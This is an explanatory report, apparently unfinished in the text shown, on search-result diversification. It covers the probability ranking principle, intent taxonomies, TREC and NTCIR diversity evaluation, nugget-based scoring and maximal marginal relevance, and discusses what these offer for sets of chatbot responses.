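# Covering ambiguous requests with several model responses: lessons from web search

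## Why one request may need several answers

The search query "UPS" has at least three unrelated meanings. Someone who types it may want to track a package sent through the United Parcel Service, buy an uninterruptible power supply (a battery that keeps a computer running through a blackout), or find the home page of the University of Puget Sound. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla et al., 2008) examines five results that a leading commercial search engine returned for the query in late 2007. In order, they were the parcel company's home page, its package-tracking page, the Wikipedia article on power supplies, the site of the UPS Store and the university's home page. Clarke and colleagues found it hard to argue that any of the five was more relevant than the others, since each is the best result for some group of users.

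An intent is what a user wants from a request, and the intent distribution is the share of users with each intent. An ambiguous request, such as "UPS", has several unrelated meanings. An underspecified request has one meaning, but users may want different aspects of it. *Search Result Diversification* (Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, 2015) gives the example of "james bond", where users may want books, films or games. According to this survey, studies of search logs and of users both found that about 16% of queries are ambiguous, and many more are underspecified to some degree. In one log from 2006, the ambiguous queries that matched a Wikipedia disambiguation page had 7.39 senses on average.

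Web search researchers have worked since the late 1990s on choosing results that serve many such users at once. Chatbots built on language models now receive the same kinds of request and can write more than one response. The search methods were designed to correct a theory of ranking, and that theory is a useful starting point for seeing what the methods might offer chatbots.

### How a search engine orders its results

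Before it receives any queries, a search engine builds an index that stores a representation of each document. In the simplest case, this is just the words in the document. The engine then compares each query with these representations, scores the documents and returns them in order of score. Hiemstra (2009) explains in *Information Retrieval Models* that the score can depend on how often the query's words occur in a document and how many hyperlinks point to it. Users read the list from the top, so a good order saves them time.

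The classic justification for this procedure is the probability ranking principle. Under this principle, an engine should estimate how likely each document is to be relevant to the user who sent the query, then sort the documents from most to least likely. This order is supposed to serve users at least as well as any other, given the data the engine has. In *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, Robertson (1977) examined when the principle can be justified and attributed it to the information scientist William Cooper. Clarke and colleagues call it the bedrock of information retrieval research.

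Sorting documents by their probability of relevance maximizes the expected number of relevant documents among the first n. If p₁ is the probability that the document in first place is relevant, p₂ the probability for the document in second place, and so on, then that expected number is p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. This sum is largest when the first n documents are the ones with the highest probabilities. Chen and Karger (2006) point out in *Less is More* that sorting this way also maximizes expected precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and expected recall, the share of all relevant documents that the engine returns.

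That sum can be a poor measure of how well the list serves its readers. Santos and colleagues, drawing on a 1991 analysis by Gordon and Lenk, name two assumptions behind the principle. The probabilities must be accurate and certain, and a document's relevance must not depend on the other documents in the list. Ambiguous queries make the first assumption doubtful, and repetitive documents the second.

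### Cooper's counterexample

Cooper also supplied the best-known case against the principle, which Robertson included in his 1977 article. Li and Zhang (2013) retell it in *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents*. In it, 150 users enter the same query. For 100 of them, any one of nine documents, s1 to s9, is good enough, and a tenth, s10, is useless. The other 50 can use only s10. The engine cannot tell which group the next user belongs to, so each of s1 to s9 has a probability of 100/150, or 2/3, of being relevant, and s10 has a probability of 1/3.

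Sorting by probability puts s10 last, so the 50 users who need it must read nine useless documents first. Moving s10 up to second place doesn't affect the larger group, because its members stop at s1 in either case.

| | Sorted by probability: s1, s2, … s9, s10 | With s10 moved up: s1, s10, s2, … s9 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the first useful document, group of 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Position of the first useful document, group of 50 | 10 | 2 |
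| Average position over all 150 users | 4 | 1.33 |
| Expected number of relevant documents in the top two | 1.33 | 1 |
| Share of users who find something useful in the top two | two thirds | all |

The sorted list does have more relevant documents in its top two on average, as the principle guarantees, but only because it gives the larger group a second document they don't need. The result would also hold if everyone in the larger group wanted all nine documents instead of stopping at one. Moving s10 up would then make those 100 people read one extra document each, while saving the other 50 people eight documents each.

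The probabilities of 2/3 for s2 and 1/3 for s10 are correct before the user has read anything. But a user who reads s1 and finds it useless must belong to the smaller group. For that user, the probability that s2 will help is zero, and the probability that s10 will help is 1. Robertson also thought the main problem was that the principle considers each document independently of the rest.

Sloan and Wang (2016), in *Dynamic Information Retrieval*, isolate the effect of that assumption with a smaller example. Two thirds of the people who search for "apple" are content with results about either the company's logo or its computers, and one third want the fruit. Sloan and Wang compute the expected search length, the average number of useless results a user passes before the first useful one. If they treat the three results as independent, the expected length is 8/27 for the order logo, computer,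 fruit and 11/27 for logo, fruit, computer, so sorting by probability looks better. If they keep each result's probability the same but account for the fact that the same people like the logo and the computers, the lengths become 2/3 and 1/3, so the mixed order has half the expected length.

Chen and Karger warn against relying on a single interpretation of a query. "Trojan horse", for example, may refer to malware or to the war in Greek legend, and a search engine that picks the most likely meaning can fill the whole list with results about it. Every result is then wrong for a user who meant something else. They proposed maximizing the probability that at least one of the first n documents is relevant. Their approximate procedure chooses each new document as if all the earlier ones were irrelevant, and on Cooper's example it picks s1 and then s10.

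The "UPS" results fit the same reasoning. Clarke and colleagues guess that the largest group of users is looking for the parcel service, the smallest for the university, and a group of intermediate size for power supplies. Yet the power supply article comes third, ahead of the UPS Store. They suggest that by the third position many parcel customers have found their page and left, so people looking for power supplies may be the largest group still reading. By the fifth position, the largest remaining group may be people looking for the university. The sizes of the groups can therefore be enough to produce a mixed list, without a separate preference for variety.

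### Novelty and diversity

A list of search results can fail its users by repeating itself or by serving only some of them. Clarke and colleagues call the remedies novelty and diversity. Novelty means that each result gives the user something earlier results did not, and diversity means that the list serves different intents. In the course slides *Diversity & Novelty* (2016), Setty and Strötgen distinguish the two by asking whether the results avoid redundancy and whether they reflect the ambiguity of the query.

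Novelty and diversity can occur separately. Five pages about the parcel service UPS, on prices, tracking, customs forms, opening hours and lost packages, would have high novelty but no diversity of meaning. A list with two near-identical pages for each of the three meanings of "UPS" would be diverse but redundant. Coverage is the share of intents that at least one item serves, so this second list would have complete coverage even though half its pages are redundant.

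Redundancy is also a large problem. Clarke and colleagues cite a study by Bernstein and Zobel, which found that more than 17% of the documents in a test collection of US government web pages were essentially duplicates of others. Most measures of search quality at the time ignored this because assessors judged each document on its own, so a copy of a relevant page counted as another relevant page. Setty and Strötgen report that when Bernstein and Zobel counted near-duplicates as irrelevant, the systems' average score fell by 20.2%. Ambiguity was even easier to overlook. Clarke and colleagues remark that TREC, the US-based conference series that builds shared test collections for search research, would have rejected a topic based on "UPS" as too ambiguous.

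The distinction matters in practice because the two properties require different information. An engine can reduce repetition by comparing documents with one another, without knowing why users sent the query. To serve different intents in proportion to their importance, it needs a list of those intents and an estimate of how many users hold each. Users may also not value the two properties equally. Clarke and colleagues mention a user study by Xu and Yin which suggested that people who look for new information mostly want more about the subtopic they already care about, not just anything new.

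### From ranked documents to written responses

A search engine, as Hiemstra stresses, tells users where documents are and does not itself answer their questions. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes the answer. It does so one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the request and everything written so far. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities and repeats the step. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

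P(response | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

For any request, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and a chatbot's reply is one sample from that distribution. Independent sampling means drawing several responses this way, with none affecting the others. A response set is several responses to the same request, whether the model samples them separately or writes them together.

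A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model is about to write the word that settles which "UPS" it will discuss, with probabilities of 0.6 for the parcel service, 0.3 for the power supply and 0.1 for the university. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the parcel service approaches one. But the setting acts on every token in the response, so a high temperature also makes wording, grammar and facts more random. Two samples can differ in nearly every sentence and still serve the same intent.

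The distribution over responses depends on how developers trained the model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often using human raters' comparisons of responses. Developers commonly fit a scoring function to the raters' choices and adjust the model so that its responses score highly. Post-training tends to concentrate the distribution on fewer responses. The benchmark NoveltyBench examines this effect by counting distinct answers in repeated samples.

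Cooper's numbers illustrate how this might happen. Suppose a model can give one answer that suits two thirds of users or another that suits the remaining third, and a response's score is the share of users it suits. A model that maximizes its average score will always give the majority's answer. Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the standard method, the best attainable distribution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. If the original model gave the two answers with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and β is 0.1, the trained model gives them with probabilities of about 98% and 2%. Five independent samples would leave out the minority's answer 13% of the time with the original model and 92% of the time with the trained one. Real scores and penalties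 vary, so these figures are only an illustration, but each response is scored without regard to what else the user will see, which is what Robertson objected to in ranking.

A chatbot may show a user two or more alternative responses to choose from, much as a search engine shows results. During post-training, developers also show candidate responses to raters and train the model on their choices. If every candidate suits the majority, a rater who wanted something else cannot express that preference, so it never reaches the training data. A model can also put the options into a single answer, for instance by explaining each of the three meanings of "UPS" in its own paragraph. Such an answer includes what every reader wanted, but each has to read through text meant for others.

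From 1998 onwards, search researchers developed formulas for choosing results that jointly serve many users, and measures for scoring the resulting lists. They designed both for an engine that selects from existing documents and a reader who starts at the top of the list. A language model has to write its candidates before it can select from them, and they may all resemble one another. The question for each formula and measure is whether the idea behind it still holds for responses that a model writes.

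## Listing the possible intents: Broder's taxonomy, the TREC Web Track and their successors

To check whether search results serve everyone who enters a query, researchers need a list of what those people might want. Search researchers first sorted queries by broad types of goal. They later made a separate list for each query, using records of what people had typed and clicked. Scoring a chatbot's set of responses in the same way would require a similar list for each prompt.

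### Types of goal

In *A taxonomy of web search*, Broder (2002) argued that web users often want something other than information, contrary to the assumption of classic information retrieval. He divided their queries into three types. Users make navigational queries to reach a particular site, such as that of the bus company Greyhound, and these generally have one right result. They make informational queries to read about a subject, usually without minding where, and these may have thousands of right results. They make transactional queries to do something on a site, such as shop or download a file.

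Broder measured how common the types were at AltaVista, then a major search engine. AltaVista showed a pop-up survey to randomly chosen users from June to November 2001 and collected 3,190 valid responses. Broder also classified 400 queries from a day's log.

| Type of query | Survey of users | Query log |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | about 39% | 48% |
| Transactional | about 36% | 30% |

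Only the survey's navigational figure comes directly from users' answers. Broder could not find a simple question that separated informational from transactional searches. He put the transactional share at 22% or more by counting people who said they were shopping online or downloading a file, then estimated it at 36% by examining 200 queries alongside the users' own descriptions of what they were looking for. Only about a tenth of users answered the survey, and they were an unusual group. Fewer than 1% of their queries were sexual, compared with about 12% in the log. The log covers all users but doesn't record why they searched, and Broder described inferring intent from a query as "usually a wild guess".

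Rose and Levinson revised the scheme in 2004, also using AltaVista's logs. They looked at each query, the results the user clicked and the queries the user sent next. They kept the navigational type and divided the informational type into narrower goals, such as getting advice or answering a specific question. They replaced the transactional type with a broader "resource" type, which includes looking for downloads or entertainment.

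Jansen, Booth and Spink (2008) automated the classification in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, applying a three-level version of Broder's types to more than 1.5 million queries. Their software labeled over 80% of the queries informational, compared with Broder's 48%, and was 74% accurate. Users may have changed between the studies, but a difference this large could also come from how each study defined the types.

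Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not separate the meanings of "jaguar". People interested in the animal and people interested in the car can have any of the three types of goal:

| | The animal | The car |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | Reach the site of a particular jaguar charity | Reach the carmaker's home page |
| Informational | Learn what jaguars eat | Read about a model's reliability |
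| Transactional | Download a photograph | Order a spare part |

Even if a search engine correctly classified the query "jaguar" as informational, it would still have to choose between zoology and car reviews. Subject categories help here, because the engine can assign the query to both animals and cars and take results from each. Santos and colleagues describe diversification methods that do this with an existing subject directory. But the car category alone contains three different intents, and a page that satisfies one may be useless for the others. Testing coverage requires a list of the specific intents within each category, which is why researchers began to write subtopics for individual queries.

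Researchers use the word "intent" inconsistently. Santos and colleagues reserve it for Broder's types and call the more specific wants "aspects", while others call those wants intents, the sense used here.

### Estimating how many queries are ambiguous

Writing subtopics is laborious, so it matters how many queries need them. Santos and colleagues report an estimate, produced by three separate methods, that about 16% of queries are ambiguous. In *Ambiguous queries*, Sanderson (2008) checked queries from a 2006 log for exact matches with Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the meanings of a term, and with entries in WordNet, a lexical database of English. Many of the ambiguous queries he found contained more than one word, although earlier researchers had assumed that longer queries were fairly unlikely to be ambiguous.

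In *Identification of Ambiguous Queries in Web Search*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2009) had five human assessors sort 60 queries into ambiguous, underspecified and clear. According to Santos and colleagues, the assessors agreed about 90% of the time on whether a query was ambiguous, but had much more trouble telling underspecified queries from clear ones. Song and colleagues then trained a classifier on human labels and ran it on a full log sample. It was right 87% of the time and labeled about 16% of the queries ambiguous. Its 13% error rate is nearly as large as the share it was meant to measure, so 16% is only a rough estimate.

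A third estimate uses click entropy, which measures how widely users' clicks spread over different pages. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of clicks that each page receives, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Click entropy is zero when everyone clicks the same page and 2 when clicks divide evenly among four pages. The method's weakness is that people with the same intent may click different pages, for instance when they compare prices for one camera.

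Each method therefore counts something slightly different. A disambiguation page can include meanings that hardly anyone searches for, and Wikipedia's page for "bond" had more than 100 entries. The agreement at 16% may be partly coincidence, and all three estimates come from 2006 logs. Still, they show that ambiguity was too common for search researchers to leave out of their tests.

A test collection consists of documents, queries and assessors' judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Researchers can run different search methods on it and compare their scores. Collections had normally given each query a single intent, which kept the judging simple. In 2007, Spärck Jones, Robertson and Sanderson called for collections that include queries with different degrees of ambiguity. As Santos and colleagues summarize the proposal, a query would represent a set of needs, chosen to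 reflect the people who might send it, and assessors would judge every document separately for each need.

TREC had tried something similar in the late 1990s, in experiments with 20 queries. Its assessors read the retrieved documents and found 398 aspects, about 20 per query. For "antarctic exploration", the list included rhodium exploration and the ozone hole. A list made this way records what the documents contain, and there is little reason to think it matches what people who type the query want to find.

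### How the TREC Web Track wrote its subtopics

In 2009, TREC's Web Track introduced a diversity task, in which systems had to return a list of pages that covered a query's subtopics without much repetition. Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff, in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*, explain how the organizers turned search logs into 50 topics, each consisting of a query and its subtopics:

1. They sampled 200 queries from a commercial search engine's log for January 2009. They preferred queries of medium popularity, because very common ones such as "ebay" are too easy and very rare ones may identify a person.
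2. For each query, an algorithm collected other queries that people were likely to send in the same session, then repeated the search from those. Starting with "the current", it found "current newspaper" and "the current radio", and from these "current newspaper nj" but also "prairie home companion", the name of an unrelated radio show.
3. The algorithm linked two queries if users had clicked the same web address after both. It then removed any query with no chain of links back to the original, which eliminated strays such as "prairie home companion".
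4. It grouped the remaining queries into clusters. "The current" had eight.
5. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs TREC, used the clusters to write subtopics and avoided strange or unusual interpretations. Each topic received between three and eight, with an average of 4.9.

The finished topic for "the current" has four subtopics, each a request for the home page of a different outlet called The Current: a program on Minnesota Public Radio, a newspaper in New Jersey, a newspaper in Hartford and a magazine in San Antonio. Several of the eight clusters seem to refer to the New Jersey paper, so the staff had to merge them.

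None of the four subtopics concerns electricity or rivers, the meanings that a person working from a dictionary would probably have listed first. The logs showed what people in the United States were looking for when they typed those two words. Santos and colleagues cite research by Radlinski and others, whose clustering method the track used. That research found that aspects mined from logs reflected real needs better than those proposed by expert judges.

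The organizers labeled each topic "ambiguous" or "faceted". They assumed that a user interested in one interpretation of an ambiguous query has no interest in the others, but that a user interested in one aspect of a faceted query may also be interested in others. Faceted queries are what this report calls underspecified. The faceted topic "volvo", for example, has subtopics for the company's home page, reviews of the XC90 SUV, semi trucks for sale, dealers, and parts. The organizers also used Broder's types to label each subtopic as navigational or informational.

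The line between ambiguous and faceted queries can be hard to draw, because people who mean the same thing by a query may still want unrelated information. *TREC 2009 Web Track Guidelines* (Craswell, Clarke and Soboroff, 2009) includes the sample query "physical therapist", which has one meaning and eight subtopics. One subtopic is the cost of an hour of therapy, and others include how much therapists earn and what training they need. A patient with a bad back may not care about salaries, just as a driver who searches for "jaguar" may not care about wild cats.

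The 18 groups in the diversity task received the queries but did not see the subtopics until they had submitted their results. Their systems searched a collection of about a billion web pages, or a smaller version with 50 million. NIST's assessors then judged whether each page satisfied each subtopic. A page could be relevant to the topic as a whole and still satisfy none of its subtopics. The organizers scored the submitted lists with measures such as α-nDCG, which rewards coverage and discounts repetition. They gave every subtopic of a query equal weight.

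The assessors found no relevant page for 18.1% of the subtopics, and only half of the 50 topics had at least one relevant page for every subtopic. The scoring software ignored subtopics with no relevant pages because no system could have covered them. A language model, by contrast, can write a response for any intent it is given. For a navigational intent, however, the response may contain an invented web address, so an assessor would have to check the address against the real site.

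The track's coordinators also sent the 50 queries to a major commercial search engine and kept only the results that appeared in the smaller collection. The resulting lists scored 0.369 on α-nDCG for the first ten results, while the best entry from a participant using that collection scored 0.282. Search companies could learn from their users' clicks and most participants could not, though the companies also had other advantages.

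### Deciding what counts as one intent

Like "jaguar", TREC's 2010 topic "bobcat" can mean a wild cat or a company, in this case one that makes tractors. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Search Result Diversity using Intent Hierarchies*, point out that three of its four subtopics concern the company. Two are about buying and selling its tractors, one is about its home page, and the fourth is about the animal. If the subtopics are weighted equally, the company receives three quarters of the total weight, whatever share of users is looking for it.

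Two lists that competing systems submitted for the query show the effect. One list covered all three company subtopics in its first ten results but missed the animal. The other covered the animal, the home page and one of the tractor subtopics. Both cover three of the four subtopics, but only the second includes both meanings.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues arranged the subtopics in a tree and scored a list at every level. The top level for "bobcat" has two branches, the company and the animal. The middle level splits the company into its tractors and its home page, and the bottom level contains the four original subtopics.

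| Coverage at each level | List without the animal | List with both meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Two meanings | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| Three groups | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Four subtopics | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Average, with equal weights for the levels | 0.64 | 0.92 |

They built such trees for 250 TREC queries from 2009 to 2013, taking about three minutes per query, and 105 of the queries needed more than one level. They could reuse the existing judgments because a page relevant to a subtopic is also relevant to the broader group above it. The same problem would arise with a chatbot, since five responses to "jaguar" about different features of the car could score well against a list with five subtopics for the car and one for the animal.

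### NTCIR: proposals and votes

NTCIR, a Japanese evaluation series that started in 1999 and concentrates on Asian languages, made finding the intents part of the competition. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) contrasts NTCIR's INTENT tasks with TREC's approach. Participants' systems received an ambiguous query and returned a ranked list of more specific queries that might express what users wanted. Assessors manually grouped these proposals by meaning and voted on the probability of each group. The list of intents could therefore grow with the proposals, whereas TREC fixed its list before any system ran.

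For the Chinese topic "mozart", three of the intents were downloading his music, reading his biography and finding his works. Each received a probability of 0.241, leaving 0.276 for all the other intents combined. These probabilities depend on how the assessors grouped the intents. If they had put the downloads and the works in one group, it would have had twice the weight of the biography. The two rounds of the task averaged 7.8 intents per Chinese query and 8.4 per Japanese query, well above TREC's 4.9 in 2009. Assessors also graded how relevant each document was to an intent, whereas TREC's 2009 judgments were only yes or no.

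Researchers later used both families of collections to compare diversification methods, including xQuAD and PM-2, which choose results according to the intents they cover. But neither family contains an intent distribution measured from users. TREC treated its subtopics as equally common, although it took them from real users' behavior. NTCIR's probabilities came from a few assessors' votes about what other people wanted. If 90% of users want one meaning of a query and 10% want another, equal weights make the rarer meaning look five times as common as it is. The assessors' votes may be closer to the true distribution, but researchers can't check this without data from users.

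### Classifying chatbot prompts

The nearest counterpart to Broder's taxonomy for prompts is part of a dataset called Infinity-Chat. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built the dataset from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They took 37,426 short English prompts that users had sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to classify each by whether it allowed one valid response or several. This left 26,070 open-ended prompts, such as a request to write a metaphor about time, and 8,817 closed-ended ones.

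Jiang and colleagues labeled about 100 of the prompts by hand and organized the labels into 6 categories and 17 subcategories. GPT-4o then labeled the full set and could give a prompt more than one label. Creative content generation was the largest category, with 58.0% of the open-ended prompts. Explaining a concept accounted for 23.6%, developing a skill for 23.5%, and brainstorming for 15.2%. GPT-4o also proposed 314 types outside the original scheme.

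These figures show that chatbot users ask for much more than facts and websites. Many open-ended prompts have no short list of meanings, and a request for a metaphor has countless good answers. However, the taxonomy is limited as a guide to coverage in the same way as Broder's. It can classify "write a metaphor about time" as a creative request, but it doesn't help determine whether the people who send it want something mournful, funny or suitable for a wedding speech.

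When preparing the data, Jiang and colleagues also removed some of the most relevant cases by rewriting ambiguous prompts to make them clearer. They accepted only prompts of 15 to 200 characters, which would have excluded a bare "jaguar" anyway. They collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of responses, with 25 people judging each example, and these show that people often disagree about which response is better. However, the raters were responding to prompts written by others, so their judgments do not reveal what the original users meant.

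### Checking for facts instead of intents

Recent work on evaluating written answers has produced another kind of detailed list, made up of nuggets. A nugget is a single fact or property that a text either contains or lacks. CoverageBench collects such lists for 334 topics from seven existing datasets, mostly to test search engines that supply a language model with source documents. If the engine misses a fact, the model may leave it out of its answer.

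The average number of nuggets or subtopics per topic ranges from 6.1 in a dataset of conversations to 29.7 in one originally designed to test fairness. Samuel and colleagues adapted some datasets that had no nuggets. For instance, they treated each useful follow-up question in a conversation as a subtopic of the whole discussion, and for the fairness dataset they used attributes such as the part of the world an article is about.

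Their results confirm that relevance and coverage can diverge. On a set of multilingual news reports, reordering the documents with a second model barely changed the relevance score, from 0.819 to 0.821, but lowered the share of nuggets covered by the first 20 documents from 0.836 to 0.786.

Samuel and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 to fill in missing judgments and checked it against human labels where they could. On one dataset, human assessors had also marked 69% of the documents it marked as relevant, and it found 90% of the documents they had marked. On another, it made 686,576 judgments and recovered 72% of the links between documents and nuggets that human annotations implied. The researchers inspected 60 of the links it had missed and concluded that only 17 were real. If that proportion held for all the misses, and all the recovered links were correct, the model would have found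 about 90% of the real links. This estimate depends on the researchers overruling earlier annotations, and they did not report a similar check of the links that appeared in both the model's judgments and the annotations.

The larger difference from the Web Track is whom the lists are for. Samuel and colleagues say their benchmark concentrates on deep information needs with many aspects. It suits a reader who wants a full report with every nugget. But each of the four groups of people who type "the current" wants just one home page. If a response contained every nugget for every group, it would have perfect coverage, but each group would still have to search it for the relevant line.

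### Writing the lists automatically

Writing nuggets takes human assessors a lot of time because they have to read about each topic first. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes nuggets automatically, each as a question with acceptable answers. For each topic, the system starts from documents that a search engine has retrieved. A language model summarizes each document and writes one to six question-and-answer pairs from the summary.

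The system then merges questions that mean the same thing. It compares numerical representations of the questions to find likely matches, and a language model confirms them. "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" and "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" become one nugget, with either 305 feet or 93 meters as an acceptable answer. After removing implausible answers, the system ranks the nuggets with a classifier that uses 19 criteria, including clarity and how well the question fits the user's stated background. It keeps the top 20.

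Li and colleagues tested whether ranking report-writing systems with these nuggets gives the same order as human work does. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. The main test covered 59 systems and 16 topics from a 2025 TREC track on multilingual reports.

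| Rankings compared | τ | Share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic and human nuggets, both with automatic scoring | 0.734 | 87% |
| Automatic nuggets with automatic scoring, and fully human evaluation | 0.505 | 75% |
| Human nuggets with automatic scoring, and fully human evaluation | 0.578 | 79% |

Once scoring was automatic, replacing the human nuggets therefore lowered agreement with the fully human evaluation by only a few percentage points. Much of the disagreement came from the scoring step, in which a model checks whether a report contains a nugget.

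When Li and colleagues kept only the 20 nuggets that occurred most often in the documents, τ fell from 0.734 to 0.541, slightly below the 0.591 they got by choosing 20 at random. Frequency in documents was evidently a poor guide to what the human assessors considered important. Estimating the popularity of intents by counting web pages, or a model's own samples, would probably have a similar problem.

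The choice of model also mattered. τ dropped to 0.319 when the nuggets came from Llama instead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues suspect circularity, because ten of the systems under test had used Llama to write their own nuggets and then built their reports around them. Those reports received inflated scores. A chatbot developer who used one model to list the intents, write the responses and judge the coverage would run the same risk. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may write better nuggets, but they would not remove this risk.

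Although the automatic and human nuggets agreed on the ranking of systems, their scores for individual topics differed widely, and the errors evened out only in the average. For one topic, the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues matched ten human nuggets with the closest automatic ones. In two pairs, the same information would answer both questions, while the other eight pairs were different questions on similar subjects. An automatic list may therefore be good enough to compare two chatbots over many prompts but unreliable for deciding what to include in the answer to a single prompt.

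### What users' choices would add

TREC's organizers had access to click data, a kind of evidence about intent that chatbots seldom produce. A page of search results offers ten alternatives, so a click shows which one a user preferred. Many people also type the same short query, so their clicks can be combined. A chatbot normally shows one response. A user who wanted a different meaning may rephrase the request or leave, but a satisfied user may also leave, so a departure doesn't show whether the response matched what the user meant.

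Prompts are also longer than queries and less likely to recur word for word. Even in search, Santos and colleagues note that a considerable number of queries are completely new to an engine, and that methods based on logs can fail to suggest anything relevant for them. Researchers have tried other sources, such as Wikipedia or the text of links, but these again reflect what people publish more than what they look for.

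Public collections such as WildChat contain some useful traces of what users meant. A follow-up message like "I meant the car" identifies an intent, but only when the model has misread the prompt and the user corrects it. Infinity-Chat categorizes prompts and includes ratings of responses, while CoverageBench and DoGMaTiQ provide facts that a good report should contain. None of them records which alternatives the users of a given prompt wanted, or in what proportions. A language model can propose a plausible list of intents, but without such a record researchers cannot tell which ones real users have or how much weight each deserves.

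A chatbot company could collect the data with a survey like Broder's, in which AltaVista asked people to describe in their own words exactly what they were looking for. The company could survey people who send a common short prompt, group their descriptions as NTCIR's assessors grouped proposals, and publish the counts. It would need 149 random respondents to have a 95% chance of hearing from at least one person with an intent that 2% of users share. If only a tenth of users answered, as in 2001, it would have to ask about 1,500. That is feasible for "jaguar", but a prompt that one person writes for one occasion may never occur again, so its alternatives would have to come from similar prompts or from a model's guesses.

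## Maximal marginal relevance: trading relevance against repetition

A search engine can avoid repetition even without a list of intents. Goffman (1964) gave a reason for doing so in *On relevance as a measure*, arguing that a document's relationship to the query is "necessary but not sufficient" to determine its relevance. As Clarke and colleagues summarize the point, a document's relevance also depends on the documents that come before it. A second page of instructions for tracking a package matches the query "UPS" as well as the first, but it is little use to someone who has just read the first.

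### The formula

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, turned this idea into a formula, maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It reorders documents that an engine has already retrieved. The new list grows by greedy selection, which means adding one document at a time and always taking the one with the highest score at that point. The score of a document d for a query q is

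λ × similarity(d, q) − (1 − λ) × (d's greatest similarity to any document already chosen)

The weight λ ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the formula ranks documents by relevance alone, and at 0 it always picks the retrieved document least similar to those already chosen. Carbonell and Goldstein advised users to start with a λ of about 0.3 to survey a subject, then reword the query and search again at about 0.7 to focus on the most important part.

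The similarity measure is often the cosine. In the simplest version, each text becomes a list of word counts, and the cosine is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. Newer systems usually replace the counts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a neural network trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

Suppose an engine retrieves four pages for "jaguar", and a review of the car has the highest similarity to the query, at 0.90. MMR puts it first, since there is nothing yet to compare it with. The other three pages then compete for second place:

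| Page | Similarity to the query | Similarity to the car review | Score at λ = 0.7 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of the car | 0.80 | 0.70 | **0.350** | 0.050 |
| What wild jaguars eat | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.290 | **0.150** |
| Menu of a restaurant called Jaguar | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

When λ is 0.7, another page about the car ranks second. At 0.5, the page about wild jaguars ranks second, and the restaurant menu would rank third, provided it is no more similar to the wild jaguar page than to the car review. The menu would rank above the price list because it has so little in common with the results above it, even though many more people presumably want the price list. At 0.3, the menu would rank second.

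### The first experiments

Carbonell and Goldstein tested MMR on five undergraduates, who searched with two methods labeled only "R" and "S". Most preferred MMR because it gave broader and more interesting topics, and four of the five chose it for a final search task. They found it better for getting an overview and quickly locating candidate documents, but preferred the ordinary ranking for looking at related documents once they had found the right area. With only five participants, the study shows little more than that some users notice the difference.

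The researchers also used MMR to write summaries by extracting sentences. In a government-run comparison of 15 summarizers in May 1998, their system's summaries were the most useful for deciding whether an article was relevant to a query, although summary length varied between systems. A separate test on 50 articles found no significant difference in the share of relevant sentences between λ values of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers saw the clearest benefit when summarizing several news stories at once, since such stories repeat a lot of background. That repetition occurs within a single subject and doesn't involve readers with different intents.

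### Novelty without a list of intents

The MMR score contains no term for the intent distribution. The scores in the table are the same whether 90% of the people who type "jaguar" want the car or 90% want the animal. IA-Select, the method in the next section, takes these shares as an input. With MMR, a designer can only change λ, which raises or lowers the overall preference for unfamiliar text.

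*Beyond Independent Relevance* (Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty, 2003) tested how well novelty substitutes for knowing the subtopics, using the 20 topics from TREC's experiments of the late 1990s. For "robotics", the assessors had listed 35 applications, including spot welding and inventory control. The paper introduced two measures, subtopic recall and subtopic precision. Subtopic recall is coverage over the first n documents. Subtopic precision compares a list with the best possible one. If the best list needs four documents to cover half the subtopics and the engine's list needs ten, precision at that level of coverage is 0.4.

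Their ranking method multiplies relevance and novelty, where MMR subtracts one similarity from another. They assigned one cost to showing a user an irrelevant document and another to showing a relevant but redundant one. If ρ is the first cost divided by the second, the ranking with the lowest expected cost sorts documents by

P(relevant) × (ρ − 1 + share of the document that is new)

An entirely new document scores three times as much as an equally relevant but entirely redundant one when ρ is 1.5, but only 25% more when ρ is 5.

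When every candidate was relevant, both settings beat a ranking by relevance at all but the lowest levels of recall. In the realistic case, with irrelevant documents among the candidates, most of the benefit disappeared:

| Method | Average subtopic precision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.332 | |
| Relevance and novelty, ρ = 1.5 | 0.305 | −8.1% |
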